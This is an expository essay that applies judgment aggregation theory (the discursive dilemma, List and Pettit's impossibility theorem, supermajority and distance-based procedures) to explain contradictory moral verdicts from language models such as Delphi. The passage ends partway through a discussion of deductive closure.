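# Inconsistent moral verdicts in language models and the theory of judgment aggregation

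## Moral verdicts, pooled judgments and the discursive dilemma

Language models often give moral answers that cannot all be true. An early case comes from Delphi, a system that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington built in 2021 and trained on crowdsourced moral judgments. According to Delphi, it is wrong to hurt a cat so that a dog can survive, wrong to hurt the dog so that the cat can survive, and wrong to let both die. Betz and Richardson (2022) reported the example in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* and suggested that such contradictions might partly come from how a model pools many people's opinions.

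If those are the only options, and at least one of them must be permissible, then the three answers cannot all be true, although any two of them are consistent. A philosopher who believes in true moral dilemmas, where every option is wrong, can accept all three answers, and can do the same in quite a few examples of this sort.

Delphi ran on a variant of T5, an older model with 11 billion parameters, so its mistakes are poor evidence about the systems of 2026. The proposed explanation is more general, because it would apply to any model that learns from many people's judgments. It comes from judgment aggregation, the study of how to combine several people's yes/no judgments on logically connected propositions into one set of judgments. The field began with the observation that people who are each perfectly consistent can vote on connected questions one at a time and reach majority answers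 that contradict each other. If a model in effect learns the majority answer to each question, it could pick up a contradiction that none of the people it learned from believed.

### Reading a verdict off a model

A verdict is a model's answer to one moral question, read as accepting or rejecting a proposition. Researchers get verdicts from models in a few ways, and the method affects what counts as a contradiction.

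The simplest method is forced choice, in which the researcher supplies a fixed set of answers and records which one the model picks. Delphi had a yes/no mode of this kind and another mode that picked the morally better of two actions. Forced choice gives clean data, but it doesn't let the model answer "it depends".

Another way is to look at token probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text (a token), so a researcher can compare the probability of "yes" with that of "no" instead of reading the printed answer. Betz and Richardson used a similar method. They blanked out the word that determined what a sentence claimed and took the model's probability for that word as its degree of belief. Turning such a probability into a verdict requires a cutoff, and one half is the natural choice.

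Free text is the closest to how people use these systems, but the hardest to score. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, the paper that introduced Delphi, report that it called throwing a metal ball "dangerous" and throwing a meatball "rude". A scorer has to decide whether "rude" counts as accepting or rejecting the proposition that throwing a meatball is morally wrong. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, an early critique of Delphi, point out that it called drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", which is sound medical advice but not a moral judgment. A verdict can also change for good reason. Delphi classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. These are three different questions, and most people would give the same answers as Delphi.

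Language models learn from other people's moral judgments at more than one stage of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from web pages, books and forums, which contain the moral opinions of a great many writers. Developers then tune the model on example answers and on raters' preferences between answers, which adds the judgments of a second, much smaller group. This later stage is unusually well documented for Delphi, whose training set held 1.7 million judgments compiled from five existing datasets. Talat and colleagues found that all five drew at least partly on Reddit, and that three relied heavily on a single forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. They also found that the crowdworkers were overwhelmingly white and based in the United States wherever the datasets gave demographics. They argue that such training could at most produce a model whose answers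 resemble a poll of that population.

Talat and colleagues also saw a problem with the poll itself. Diverse people give conflicting moral judgments, so a model that treats all of those judgments as correct will contradict itself. Taking the majority verdict on each question prevents contradictory answers to the same question, but it does not guarantee that answers to different questions will be consistent with each other.

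### One hundred annotators

Suppose that 100 annotators, people who label data for a model to learn from, judge three propositions:

- p: animals can suffer in the way that matters morally.
- q: killing such beings for food is wrong.
- r: killing animals for food is wrong.

Everyone accepts that r holds exactly when p and q both hold. The annotators split like this:

| Annotators | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
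| 30 | accept | accept | accept |
| 36 | accept | reject | reject |
| 34 | reject | accept | reject |
| Majority | accept (66) | accept (64) | reject (70) |

Each annotator's judgments are consistent. The 36 might think that animals do suffer but that a painless death wrongs nobody. The 34 might think that killing a being that can suffer in the way that matters would be wrong, but doubt that animals can. Both groups reject r, for different reasons. Yet majorities hold that animals can suffer in the way that matters, that killing such beings for food is wrong, and that killing animals for food is not wrong. This is a discursive dilemma, in which majorities of individually consistent people accept jointly inconsistent propositions.

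This happens because the majority for p and the majority for q are mostly different people, with only 30 annotators in both. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, give a starker case, in which three employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do it if and only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these conditions. So each condition passes by two votes to one, but no one votes for the pay sacrifice that follows from them.

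The contradiction requires at least three propositions. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, and since that member is consistent, the two propositions they accept can both be true. Three majorities need not have a member in common, so the three propositions they accept can be inconsistent. List (2009) states the general condition in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, a review of the field. The agenda is the set of propositions up for judgment, together with their negations. Majority voting can produce an inconsistent result if the agenda contains a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions, meaning propositions that cannot all be true but become consistent when any one of them is removed. Here that set is p, q and the negation of r.

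A consistent annotator accepts at most two of those three propositions, so the three levels of support can never add up to more than 200 percent. In the example they add up to exactly that (66, 64 and 70). At least one of the three propositions must therefore have the support of two thirds of the group or less, so majority voting does not produce this kind of contradiction when nearly everyone accepts each proposition.

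Majority voting could produce inconsistent verdicts like Delphi's on the cat and the dog. If a third of annotators would hurt the cat, a third would hurt the dog and a third would leave both alone, and each annotator considers the other two options wrong, then a two-thirds majority considers each option wrong. Betz and Richardson claim only that pooling might explain part of the inconsistency, not that Delphi's training data looked like this.

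An ordinary accuracy test would not detect this inconsistency, because it scores each answer separately. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi gave the correct judgment on 92.8 percent of unseen examples, which is a score of this kind. A model that matched the majority of the hundred annotators on each of p, q and r would score 100 percent even though its three answers contradict each other.

Whether the verdicts are inconsistent also depends on how they are read. The vote shares for p, q and r, meaning the proportions of people who accept each proposition, are 66, 64 and 30 percent. These numbers are coherent as probabilities, because if p has probability 0.66 and q has 0.64, then both together must have at least 0.30, which is r's share. The contradiction appears only when each share is rounded to a yes or a no. A model would therefore contradict itself if it were forced to choose yes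 or no, but not if it reported its vote shares.

### Four conditions on a fair vote

To find out whether only majority voting has this fault, List and Pettit set out conditions that one might want any procedure for turning individual judgments into collective ones to meet. In plain words, the conditions are as follows.

- Universal domain: the procedure has to work for every possible combination of complete and consistent individual judgments. It cannot turn away the 30–36–34 split for being awkward.
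- Anonymity: only the judgments count, and it makes no difference who holds them. If two annotators swapped all their answers, the result would stay the same.
- Systematicity: the verdict on every proposition is the same function of people's judgments on that proposition alone. If exactly the same annotators accepted p and r, the two would have to get the same verdict.
- Collective rationality: the combined judgments must be complete and consistent, and so include whatever follows from them. Accepting p and q while rejecting r fails this.

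The name for the last condition comes from List's later review. The 2002 paper includes the condition in its definition of an acceptable result, requiring judgments to be complete, consistent and deductively closed. List also splits systematicity into independence, which requires the verdict on a proposition to depend only on judgments about that proposition, and neutrality, which requires the rule to be the same for every proposition.

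Majority voting meets the first three conditions, ties aside, but fails the fourth. List and Pettit proved that every other procedure also fails at least one of the four, even on agendas with very simple logical connections.

These conditions describe committees, and they fit a language model unevenly. Anonymity is doubtful because someone who posts a thousand times supplies a thousand texts, while a silent reader supplies none. (Betz and Richardson assume, for the sake of argument, that each text has one vote.) The most important condition to examine is systematicity, which List and Pettit themselves call demanding. Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, goes further and says that it has only technical advantages and no normative standing. That is a strong objection to imposing systematicity on a committee, but it is somewhat beside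 the point for a model, where systematicity could hold without anyone choosing it. The
 question for a model is whether training makes its answer on r depend only on what people wrote about r, regardless of what they wrote about p and q.

### From the courtroom to a general problem

The idea came from American legal scholarship. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager studied courts with several judges, and their standard example of the doctrinal paradox is a breach-of-contract suit before three judges. The defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge finds a valid contract but no breach, another finds a breach but no valid contract, and the third finds both. The defendant wins by two to one if the court votes on liability directly, but loses if it votes on each issue and then applies the law.

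Sources disagree about when the paradox was discovered. List credits a 1986 paper, as does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*. Mongin says that the paradox is not in that paper, and that it first appears in a 1992 article by Kornhauser and becomes central in Kornhauser and Sager's joint work of 1993. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions earlier related work by Poisson in 1837 and the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921, as well as by Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that majority preferences can be cyclic.

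In 2001 the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that the problem can arise not only in courts but in any group that needs a common position on several connected propositions. He called the general problem the discursive dilemma. In their 2002 paper, Pettit and Christian List modelled it formally and proved the first impossibility theorem. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) describes similar inconsistencies beyond yes/no questions, when a group takes the average or the median of its members' judgments on several connected variables.

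Mongin insists that the paradox and the dilemma are different problems, a distinction that is useful for language models. The paradox is a clash between two methods, and it needs someone to say which propositions are premises and which is the conclusion. The dilemma is a contradiction within the collective judgments themselves and requires no such labels. Nobody labels premises and conclusions in web text, so if models do inherit contradictions from their sources, they inherit the dilemma, and the paradox returns when someone tries to repair those contradictions.

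Mongin also describes a version of the court case in which three judges each decide alone, and a fourth judge later has to make the best of the case law they have left. Should the fourth judge consider only how the earlier cases came out, or also what the other judges found on each issue? A model is in roughly this position, with many more predecessors, so this version is closer to its situation than any committee is.

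### Two open questions

This mechanism may explain the contradictions that models produce. Training pushes a model to match the distribution of its training text, so its confidence in a sentence should track how often people affirm that sentence. Pooling judgments sentence by sentence in this way is what creates discursive dilemmas. Betz and Richardson found this pattern in small models trained on the writings of simulated authors, but they say its role in models trained on natural language is unsettled.

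The arithmetic of voting suggests that contradictions caused by pooling should appear in sets of three or more connected propositions, on matters where people are divided. If a model accepts a claim and its direct negation, there must be some other explanation, at least if the same people's judgments lie behind both answers. One of Betz and Richardson's examples also needs another explanation. A model called XLM-RoBERTa placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw. This contradiction has the same structure as the one about the cat and the dog, but it is hard to believe that a majority of writers anywhere put Paris north of Warsaw.

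The other question is how training might remove the contradiction. Consistency training rewards a model for answers that agree across wordings or fit together logically. Suppose a model has absorbed the majority verdicts of the hundred annotators, and such training removes the contradiction by changing a single verdict. The model could keep p and q and switch to accepting r, against 70 annotators. This would match a premise-based procedure, which takes votes on the premises and derives everything else by logic. But the model could also keep rejecting r and give up either p, against 66 annotators, or q, against 64. List and Pettit note that a group can reason backwards in this way, from a rejected conclusion to a rejected premise. A reward for consistency alone would be the same in all three cases, so something else about the training must determine which procedure the model follows, and therefore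 whether it calls killing animals for food wrong.

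## What follows when an aggregator gives up consistency

Majority voting violates only one of List and Pettit's four conditions, collective rationality, so it is the standard example of a procedure that keeps systematicity and gives up consistency. But it can produce only certain kinds of contradictions. If language models pool people's opinions in the same way, their contradictions should be of those kinds too.

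### The theorem and its proof

List and Pettit assume a group of at least two people and an agenda that contains two distinct propositions, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation. They also assume that each person's judgments are complete (for every proposition on the agenda, the person accepts either it or its negation), consistent, and deductively closed (the person accepts any proposition on the agenda that follows from others they accept). They prove that no procedure meeting universal domain, anonymity and systematicity can guarantee collective judgments with these same three properties. The theorem also holds if "P or Q" or "if P then Q" replaces "P and Q".

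If an aggregator satisfies both systematicity and anonymity, its verdict on a proposition depends only on how many people support it. Two propositions with equally many supporters must therefore get the same verdict, even if the supporters are different people.

Suppose one person accepts both P and Q, a second accepts only P, and a third accepts only Q. P, Q and the negation of "P and Q" then have two supporters each, so the procedure must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it accepts P and Q while denying that both are true. If it rejects them, it has rejected the negation of "P and Q", so completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", which entails the P it has rejected.

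Larger odd groups have the same problem. Each extra pair of people, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both, adds one supporter to each of the three propositions. If the group size is even, the same construction gives "P and Q" and its negation equal support, so the procedure must accept both or neither.

The proof doesn't depend on majorities, so it also applies to a rule that requires two-thirds support, and even to one that accepts a proposition whenever an odd number of people accept it.

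Dropping anonymity, on the earlier objection that a prolific writer counts many times in a training corpus, doesn't ensure consistency. List reports a theorem by Pauly and van Hees that removes anonymity and keeps the other conditions. The only procedures that meet those conditions are dictatorships, in which the collective judgments are always those of one fixed person. Even if training weighted authors very unequally, contradictions would still be possible unless a single author determined every judgment.

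The theorem guarantees only that, for any given procedure, some combination of opinions will produce inconsistent verdicts, and it doesn't show that the opinions in an actual corpus do so. It also doesn't cover models that decline to answer. A researcher who forces a yes or no imposes completeness, and a model that was free to say "people disagree about this" might avoid the contradiction.

List and Pettit's definition of consistency is weaker than the everyday one. It only forbids accepting a proposition together with its negation, so it allows a set containing "P", "if P then Q" and "not Q". Deductive closure excludes this set, because it requires anyone who accepts the first two propositions to accept Q as well. They consider a group that accepts every majority judgment but not what follows from those judgments. Such a group never affirms both a proposition and its negation, but it would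 if it worked out the implications. List and Pettit think this is too irrational to guide action, but it fairly describes a model that answers each question separately, where the contradiction appears only when a user puts three answers together.

### Why two majorities agree and three may not

Two majorities cannot contradict each other because they share at least one consistent voter, but three majorities may have no voter common to all of them. With 101 voters, two majorities of 51 have 102 members in total, so at least one voter must belong to both. Three such majorities have 153 members in total, counting repeats, and no one has to belong to all three because 101 voters could each belong to two, which would make 202.

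This overlap argument also works for weighted votes, because any two sets of authors that each hold more than half the total weight must share an author.

Majority verdicts are guaranteed to be consistent exactly when no minimally inconsistent set on the agenda has more than two members. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2018) credits this result to Nehring and Puppe (2007) and proves a version of it for an odd number of voters. In that version, majority verdicts always obey the rules that bind the voters exactly when those rules can all be written in the form "this or that", with at most two parts each. The rule that P and Q together imply R has three parts (not P, or not Q, or R), so majority verdicts can break it.

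The overlap argument shows that majority voting never accepts both members of an inconsistent pair, but it can accept every member of a larger minimally inconsistent set. Choose any three members of such a set. Suppose a third of the voters reject only the first, another third reject only the second, and the remaining third reject only the third, and that all voters accept everything else in the set. Each voter's position is consistent, because removing any one member makes the rest of the set consistent. Yet each of the three chosen propositions has two-thirds support and the others have unanimous support, so the majority accepts the whole inconsistent set.

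Larger minimally inconsistent sets can lead to inconsistent collective verdicts even when people nearly agree. Suppose ten moral principles form such a set and each tenth of the population rejects a different one. Every principle then has 90 percent support, but the ten cannot all be satisfied together. According to List, a rule always gives consistent verdicts if it demands more than (k − 1)/k support, where k is the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set. For k = 10, that threshold is 90 percent.

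The same structure appears outside arguments with premises and a conclusion. Grandi includes the Ostrogorski paradox, in which each voter supports whichever party they agree with on most issues. In a moral version, five people might judge a policy by its fairness, its benefits and its respect for freedom. Suppose each person calls the policy acceptable if they think it passes at least two of these three tests. Three people each think it passes a different single test, and the other two think it passes all three. Each test then gets three votes out of five, so the policy passes every test by majority vote, yet three of the five people judge it unacceptable.

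### Rewording, reordering and negation

When an agenda consists of two sentences that mean the same thing, consistent people accept both or neither. The two sentences therefore have the same supporters, so any systematic procedure, not only majority voting, must give them the same verdict.

A procedure that meets only independence could require half the votes for one wording of a claim and two thirds for another, so a claim with 60 percent support would pass in one wording and fail in the other. Mongin (2018) notes a related limit in *Judgment Aggregation*. Independence stops anyone from changing a verdict by adding or removing other propositions, but Cariani, Pauly and Snyder have shown that the choice of language for the agenda can still influence collective judgments.

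Majority pooling also predicts no presentation flips, which are changes of verdict caused only by the order or labels of the options. Whether "wrong" is option A or option B, the proposition is the same and so are the people who accept it.

Negation needs a little more care, because here systematicity alone is not enough. With a cutoff of one half, a claim and its negation cannot both pass, since their vote shares add up to 100 percent. With a cutoff of 40 percent, a claim with 55 percent support and its negation with 45 percent would both pass. With a cutoff of 60 percent, neither would. Mongin expects the same pattern in general, with inconsistency at low cutoffs and gaps at high ones. A model with a bias towards "yes" behaves like a voting rule with a low cutoff, so it could contradict itself under plain negation even if it had learned the vote shares perfectly. (The test has to use a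 real negation. "Good" is not the negation of "wrong", because an act can be neither.)

Majority pooling predicts contradictions among three or more connected propositions, but none when a researcher rewords a question, reorders its options or negates it. This prediction assumes that the people behind the data are consistent. Suppose 8 percent of them answer two equivalent wordings differently. The vote share can then move by at most 8 points between wordings, so the verdict can change only if the share is within 8 points of one half. Careless or suggestible people could therefore explain some changes of verdict on closely divided questions, but not on questions where 90 percent of people agree.

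### When each wording has its own voters

The prediction for rewording may not hold. People who disagree about a practice often use different names for it, so the two wordings may come from different writers.

Suppose that 1,000 authors write about whether a doctor may give a lethal drug to a dying patient who asks for it. Some call this "aid in dying" and others call it "assisted suicide". Every author would give the same answer under either name, but each uses only one of them. The numbers are invented:

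| Authors | Write "aid in dying" | Write "assisted suicide" | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say it is permissible | 360 | 90 | 450 |
| Say it is wrong | 110 | 440 | 550 |
| Share saying permissible | 77% | 17% | 45% |

A model that learns the majority view for each phrase will label "aid in dying" permissible and "assisted suicide" wrong, even though no author holds both views. If all 1,000 authors had voted on the practice, the majority would have judged it wrong under both names.

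Chance can have the same effect. Suppose that 60 percent of a population accepts a claim, and a developer sends each of two equivalent wordings to its own panel of five randomly drawn annotators. Each panel has about a 68 percent chance of a majority for the claim, so the two panels disagree about 43 percent of the time. When they disagree, a model that learned both labels would learn a contradiction created by the sampling, even if all ten annotators were consistent.

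The drawback of this explanation is that the model no longer treats propositions systematically. The 1,000 authors have the same opinion about both wordings, yet the verdicts differ because they also depend on who chose which words. The guarantee for pairs of propositions no longer holds either, since it required both majorities to come from one group. Two answers can then contradict each other just as three can, and the discursive dilemma is no longer needed to explain either case.

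This explanation also needs evidence of its own, because researchers could attribute almost any change of verdict to different authors after the fact. They could check whether a verdict moves towards the side that favours the wording, as it does in the table. It should hardly move when they swap two words that neither side prefers, and it shouldn't move at all when they exchange the labels A and B, because neither label is tied to a particular group of authors.

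### Vote shares and the cutoff

The majority verdict on a claim is yes whether 51 or 99 percent of people accept it, so the verdict leaves out the size of the majority. The 100 annotators' vote shares, by contrast, were coherent as probabilities, as are those of any group whose members all have complete and consistent judgments.

Each such person describes one way the world could be. The vote share of a proposition is the proportion of people whose version of the world makes it true, and these proportions obey the rules of probability. The shares of a claim and its negation add up to 100 percent, equivalent claims have equal shares, and no claim has a larger share than a claim that follows from it. The group's vote shares could therefore be the degrees of belief of a single coherent person.

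The trouble comes from rounding to yes or no. Dietrich and List (2018), in *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs*, prove that for a single believer, outside limiting cases, no rule for turning degrees of belief into yes/no beliefs meets four initially plausible conditions. The result follows directly from the judgment-aggregation version of Kenneth Arrow's theorem, the classic impossibility result about combining preferences. One difficulty they want to avoid is the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9 percent chance of losing. Someone who believes whatever is at least 99 percent likely will believe that each ticket will lose and also that one will win.

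A model with coherent degrees of belief that were not pooled from many people would produce the same inconsistent triples once a researcher applied a cutoff. Inconsistent triples are therefore compatible with the pooling explanation but are not good evidence for it over this alternative. A match between the model's probabilities and the vote shares of an identifiable population would be better evidence.

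A model's probabilities can also show that they are not plain vote shares. Take three patients, x, y and z, and ask which of each pair a doctor should treat first. A third of people rank them x, y, z, another third rank them y, z, x, and the rest rank them z, x, y. A different two thirds then put x before y, y before z, and z before x. This is Condorcet's paradox of cyclic majorities, a special case of the problem with triples.

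As with the annotators' three propositions, the vote shares can add up to at most 2 (counting 100 percent as 1), and three shares of two thirds reach this limit. If sharpening raises each share to 0.9, the total becomes 2.7, which no population of consistent people can produce. Researchers can therefore use the total to detect impossible shares without survey data.

Lowering a model's temperature is an easy way to produce sharpening, because it makes likely answers even more likely. If the model chooses between two answers, a temperature of about 0.32 raises a share of two thirds to 0.9. A cutoff is the extreme case, in which every share above one half becomes 1 and the total becomes 3.

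Sharpening makes probabilities incoherent only across larger sets of sentences. If it turns two thirds into 0.9, it turns one third into 0.1, so the probabilities of a claim and its negation still add up to 1, and equivalent sentences still get equal probabilities. A moderately overconfident model would thus show the same pattern as majority voting, with coherent probabilities for pairs but not for triples.

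### Asking the same question twice

So far the model has given its most likely answer every time. In ordinary use, models usually draw their answers at random according to their probabilities, which creates a simpler kind of contradiction.

Suppose that a model says yes with probability v, where v is the share of votes for yes, and that a user asks it the same question in two separate conversations. The model contradicts itself if it says yes and then no, or no and then yes. Each order has probability v(1 − v), so the probability of a contradiction is 2v(1 − v). A model that perfectly reproduced a 70–30 split of opinion would therefore contradict itself in 42 percent of such pairs. The rate peaks at 50 percent when opinion is evenly divided, and falls to 18 percent at v = 0.9 and about 2 percent at v = 0.99.

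The calculation is the same if the question is reworded or negated between the two conversations. If the claim gets a yes with probability v, its negation gets a yes with probability 1 − v, and the two answers contradict each other with probability 2v(1 − v), as before. So a model that is only answering at random could appear to be sensitive to wording. An audit that counts changes of verdict between wordings also needs to measure how often the verdict changes when the wording stays the same.

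Sets of three answers can also be jointly inconsistent. If the model draws each answer independently, using the vote shares of the 100 annotators (66, 64 and 30 percent) as probabilities, this happens about 47 percent of the time. In 30 of those 47 percentage points, the model accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion, as majority voting does. In the other 17, it accepts the conclusion while rejecting at least one premise, which majority voting could never do.

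Researchers often ask a model the same question many times and take the most common answer, which removes most of the randomness. If the model answers yes with probability v = 0.7, the majority of 25 answers is yes about 98 percent of the time. But this is a majority vote over the model's answers, so it removes contradictions between repeats and brings back the discursive dilemma. A model that instead picked one author at random and gave that author's answers throughout a conversation would be consistent within each conversation, though not between conversations.

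### How often majorities conflict

How often the dilemma occurs depends on how opinions are distributed. List's *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (2005) calculates the probability under several assumptions, including "impartial culture", under which each person is equally likely to hold any of the consistent sets of judgments. As the group grows, the probability approaches 1 under some conditions and 0 under others. List suggests that the dilemma is likely under plausible conditions. An earlier version, *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (2001), suggests that it is more likely than Condorcet's paradox.

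*The Semi-random Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradoxes* (Liu and Xia, 2022) extends this to any number of premises, any rule that links the premises to one conclusion, and any fixed cutoffs. An adversary chooses a possibly different distribution for each person from a given set, and each person's judgments then vary randomly and independently. Every combination of judgments on the premises must have at least some minimum probability.

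Under these assumptions there are only four possibilities as the number of people, n, increases. The probability of a paradox is zero, or shrinks exponentially, or shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, or doesn't shrink towards zero.

Two of their examples show how the distribution of opinions determines whether a paradox becomes more or less likely as the group grows. In both, the conclusion is true exactly when two premises are true. In the first, 32 percent of people on average accept both premises, 32 percent only the first, 32 percent only the second, and 4 percent neither. Each premise then has 64 percent support but the conclusion has only 32 percent, so the expected outcome is that a majority accepts each premise and rejects the conclusion. This paradox becomes more certain in larger groups. In the second example, 64 percent accept both premises and the rest divide equally among the other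 three positions. Each premise then has 76 percent support and the conclusion has 64 percent. Since all three have majority support, the chance of a paradox shrinks exponentially as the group grows.

Impartial culture is a borderline case, in which each member accepts each premise with a probability of exactly 50 percent and the conclusion with a probability of 25 percent. In a large group with an odd number of members, each premise wins a majority about half the time, independently of the other, and the conclusion almost always loses. The paradox therefore occurs in about one case in four. This figure applies to a population without real opinions, so we can infer little from it about moral questions.

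One of Liu and Xia's cases supports the prediction about rewording. When the conclusion is equivalent to a single premise and both have a cutoff of one half, the paradox can only occur if the vote is tied and the tie is broken one way for the premise and the other way for the conclusion. This can't happen with an odd number of people, and with an even number n its probability is at most of order 1/√n, which is very small for a corpus with millions of authors.

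With such large numbers, chance has almost no effect in the other cases either, and the outcome depends on the vote shares. Suppose two premises have equal support and people's opinions on one are unrelated to their opinions on the other. The majority then accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion if support for each premise is between 50 and about 71 percent. With three premises the range extends to about 79 percent, and with ten to about 93 percent. Moral arguments with many premises should therefore be more vulnerable to this inconsistency than those with few.

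People's moral opinions are usually related, however. List describes a condition called unidimensional alignment, under which people can be ordered along a line, for instance from secular to religious, so that each proposition's supporters are all on one side and its opponents all on the other. The majority verdicts are then those of the person in the middle, so they are consistent if that person's verdicts are. To the extent that moral opinion follows a single divide like this, pooling will produce fewer contradictions than the calculation with unrelated premises implies.

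Nobody knows which case is typical. Liu and Xia say it is unclear how often the paradox occurs in practice, partly because courts and similar bodies produce little usable data. Their experiments use simulated votes. They also assume that people's judgments vary independently, which is doubtful for web text, where authors copy and quote each other. These results make the dilemma a plausible source of contradictions on divisive questions, but they don't establish how often a model should produce them.

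### What each explanation predicts

The table compares majority pooling with three other explanations. The last, sensitivity to form, means that a model reacts to particular words or positions regardless of what people believe. Predictions marked "published" come from applying the theorems in Grandi, List, and Liu and Xia to a model, while those marked "derived" rest on the arguments and arithmetic above. The predictions in the first two rows and the last row assume that the model always gives its most likely answer.

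| Explanation | Rewording | Plain negation | Three or more connected propositions | Repeating the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority verdicts of one group of people | No change (published) | No contradiction (published) | Contradictions where opinion is divided (published) | No change (derived) |
| A different group of people for each wording | Changes towards the side that uses the wording; none from reordering (derived) | Contradictions if different people write each version (derived) | Contradictions possible (derived) | No change (derived) |
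| Answers drawn in proportion to vote share | Changes at the rate 2v(1 − v) (derived) | Contradictions at the same rate (derived) | Contradictions even where majority verdicts are consistent (derived) | Changes at the rate 2v(1 − v) (derived) |
| Sensitivity to form | Changes even where people agree, including from reordering (derived) | Contradictions even where people agree (derived) | Contradictions unrelated to vote shares (derived) | No change (derived) |

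## Procedures that restore consistency and what each gives up

Most of the 100 annotators think that animals can suffer in the way that matters morally (p), most think that killing such beings for food is wrong (q), and most deny that killing animals for food is wrong (r). Since r is true exactly when p and q are both true, only four complete sets of verdicts are consistent: accept all three, accept only p, accept only q, or reject all three. A procedure that avoids the contradiction has to pick one of these four or leave some question unanswered.

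List and Pettit's theorem implies that any procedure that restores consistency must also break at least one of their four conditions. The table shows the results of applying the main proposals to the example. Systematicity combines independence and neutrality, and completeness is part of collective rationality.

| Procedure | p | q | r | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | accept | accept | accept | Independence |
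| Conclusion-based | silent | silent | reject | Completeness, neutrality |
| Distance-based | accept | reject | reject | Independence |
| Sequential, best-supported verdict first | accept | reject | reject | Independence |
| Sequential, p and q first | accept | accept | accept | Independence |
| Supermajority of more than two thirds | silent | silent | reject | Completeness |
| Unanimity | silent | silent | silent | Completeness |

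### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

The premise-based procedure takes votes on p and q, which pass with 66 and 64 votes. It then derives r from them, against the judgment of 70 annotators. It satisfies independence for p and q, but its verdict on r depends on the annotators' judgments about p and q. If the 36 annotators who accept only p came to reject it too, nobody's judgment on r would change, but support for p would fall to 30 and the procedure would reject r.

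The conclusion-based procedure puts only r to a vote, and the annotators reject it by 70 to 30. The procedure keeps independence but gives up neutrality, because only r is decided by majority. It also provides no explanation for the verdict, because the 70 annotators who reject r don't share a reason.

List's *Collective Wisdom* retells a historical case from Jon Elster. In 1789 the French Constituent Assembly had to decide whether to have one legislative chamber or two. Reactionaries thought two chambers would stabilise the regime, but they didn't want stability. Radicals wanted stability but thought two chambers would undermine it. Only the moderates both wanted stability and thought two chambers would provide it. The three groups were about the same size, so a majority supported each premise and a majority opposed the conclusion. The Assembly voted only on the conclusion, and the proposal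 for two chambers lost.

### Counting disagreements

The distance-based procedure, which List credits to Pigozzi (2006), compares every consistent set of verdicts with the annotators' own verdicts. It counts how many annotators disagree with each verdict in a set, adds up the counts, and chooses the set with the lowest total.

| Verdicts | Disagree on p | Disagree on q | Disagree on r | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
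| Accept all three | 34 | 36 | 70 | 140 |
| Accept only p | 34 | 64 | 30 | 128 |
| Accept only q | 66 | 36 | 30 | 132 |
| Reject all three | 66 | 64 | 30 | 160 |

The procedure therefore accepts p and rejects q and r. The majority verdicts have only 100 disagreements, but they are inconsistent. Overruling one of them adds the margin by which it won, which is 28 for q, 32 for p and 40 for the rejection of r. Overruling one majority is enough to restore consistency here, so the procedure overrules the one with the smallest margin.

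This breaks independence, because whether the procedure accepts q depends on what q's supporters think about p. If the 34 annotators who accept only q also accepted p, and therefore r, q would still have the same 64 supporters, but the procedure would now accept it.

The result also depends on how many times a question appears on the agenda. If the agenda lists p and q in two wordings each, every disagreement about them counts twice. Accepting everything now produces 210 disagreements, compared with 226 for accepting only p and 234 for accepting only q. The procedure switches to accepting r, although no annotator has changed their mind.

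### Taking the propositions in order

A sequential procedure considers the propositions one at a time in a fixed order. It adopts the majority verdict on each proposition unless that verdict conflicts with the earlier verdicts, in which case it adopts what they imply.

Suppose the order follows the size of the majorities. The procedure rejects r (70 votes), then accepts p (66 votes). These two verdicts imply that q is false, so the procedure rejects q despite 64 votes for it. If the procedure starts with p and q, it accepts both and then has to accept r. The premise-based procedure is thus a sequential procedure that puts the premises first.

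In this example any two of the majority verdicts are consistent, so the contradiction arises only at the third proposition considered, and the majority verdict on that proposition is always overturned. Of the six possible orders, two lead to accepting all three propositions, two to accepting only p, and two to accepting only q.

List calls this path dependence and thinks it can be a virtue or a vice. Some propositions may deserve priority, as a constitution does over ordinary law. But whoever sets the order can then choose the outcome. Ordering the propositions by support takes this choice away from the agenda setter and also avoids the problem with duplicate wordings. Listing p and q twice doesn't change how many people support them, so the procedure still accepts p and rejects q and r.

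### Requiring more than a majority

Another option is to keep systematicity and require more votes. The largest minimally inconsistent set here has three members (p, q and the negation of r), so by the (k − 1)/k formula a proposition needs more than two thirds of the votes, or at least 67 out of 100. Any three groups of 67 leave out at most 99 people in total, so at least one annotator belongs to all three. Since that annotator is consistent, the propositions the three groups accept can't contradict one another.

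Only the rejection of r passes, with 70 votes. The procedure gives no verdict on p, which falls one vote short, or on q. The conclusion-based procedure gives the same result, but here no one had to label r as the conclusion.

Consistency of this kind doesn't ensure that the group accepts what follows from its own verdicts. If 40 annotators accepted p, q and r, 30 accepted only p and 30 accepted only q, then p and q would both pass with 70 votes. But r would have 40 votes and its negation 60, so the group would accept both premises but neither the conclusion nor its negation.

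Requiring this as well (deductive closure) rules out most of these procedures. Dietrich and List (2006), in *Judgment aggregation without full rationality*, drop the requirement that collective judgments be complete and require only deductive closure. Their theorem applies to agendas that meet two conditions:

- The agenda contains a minimally inconsistent set of at least three propositions.
- It contains a minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent if an even number of its members are replaced by their negations.

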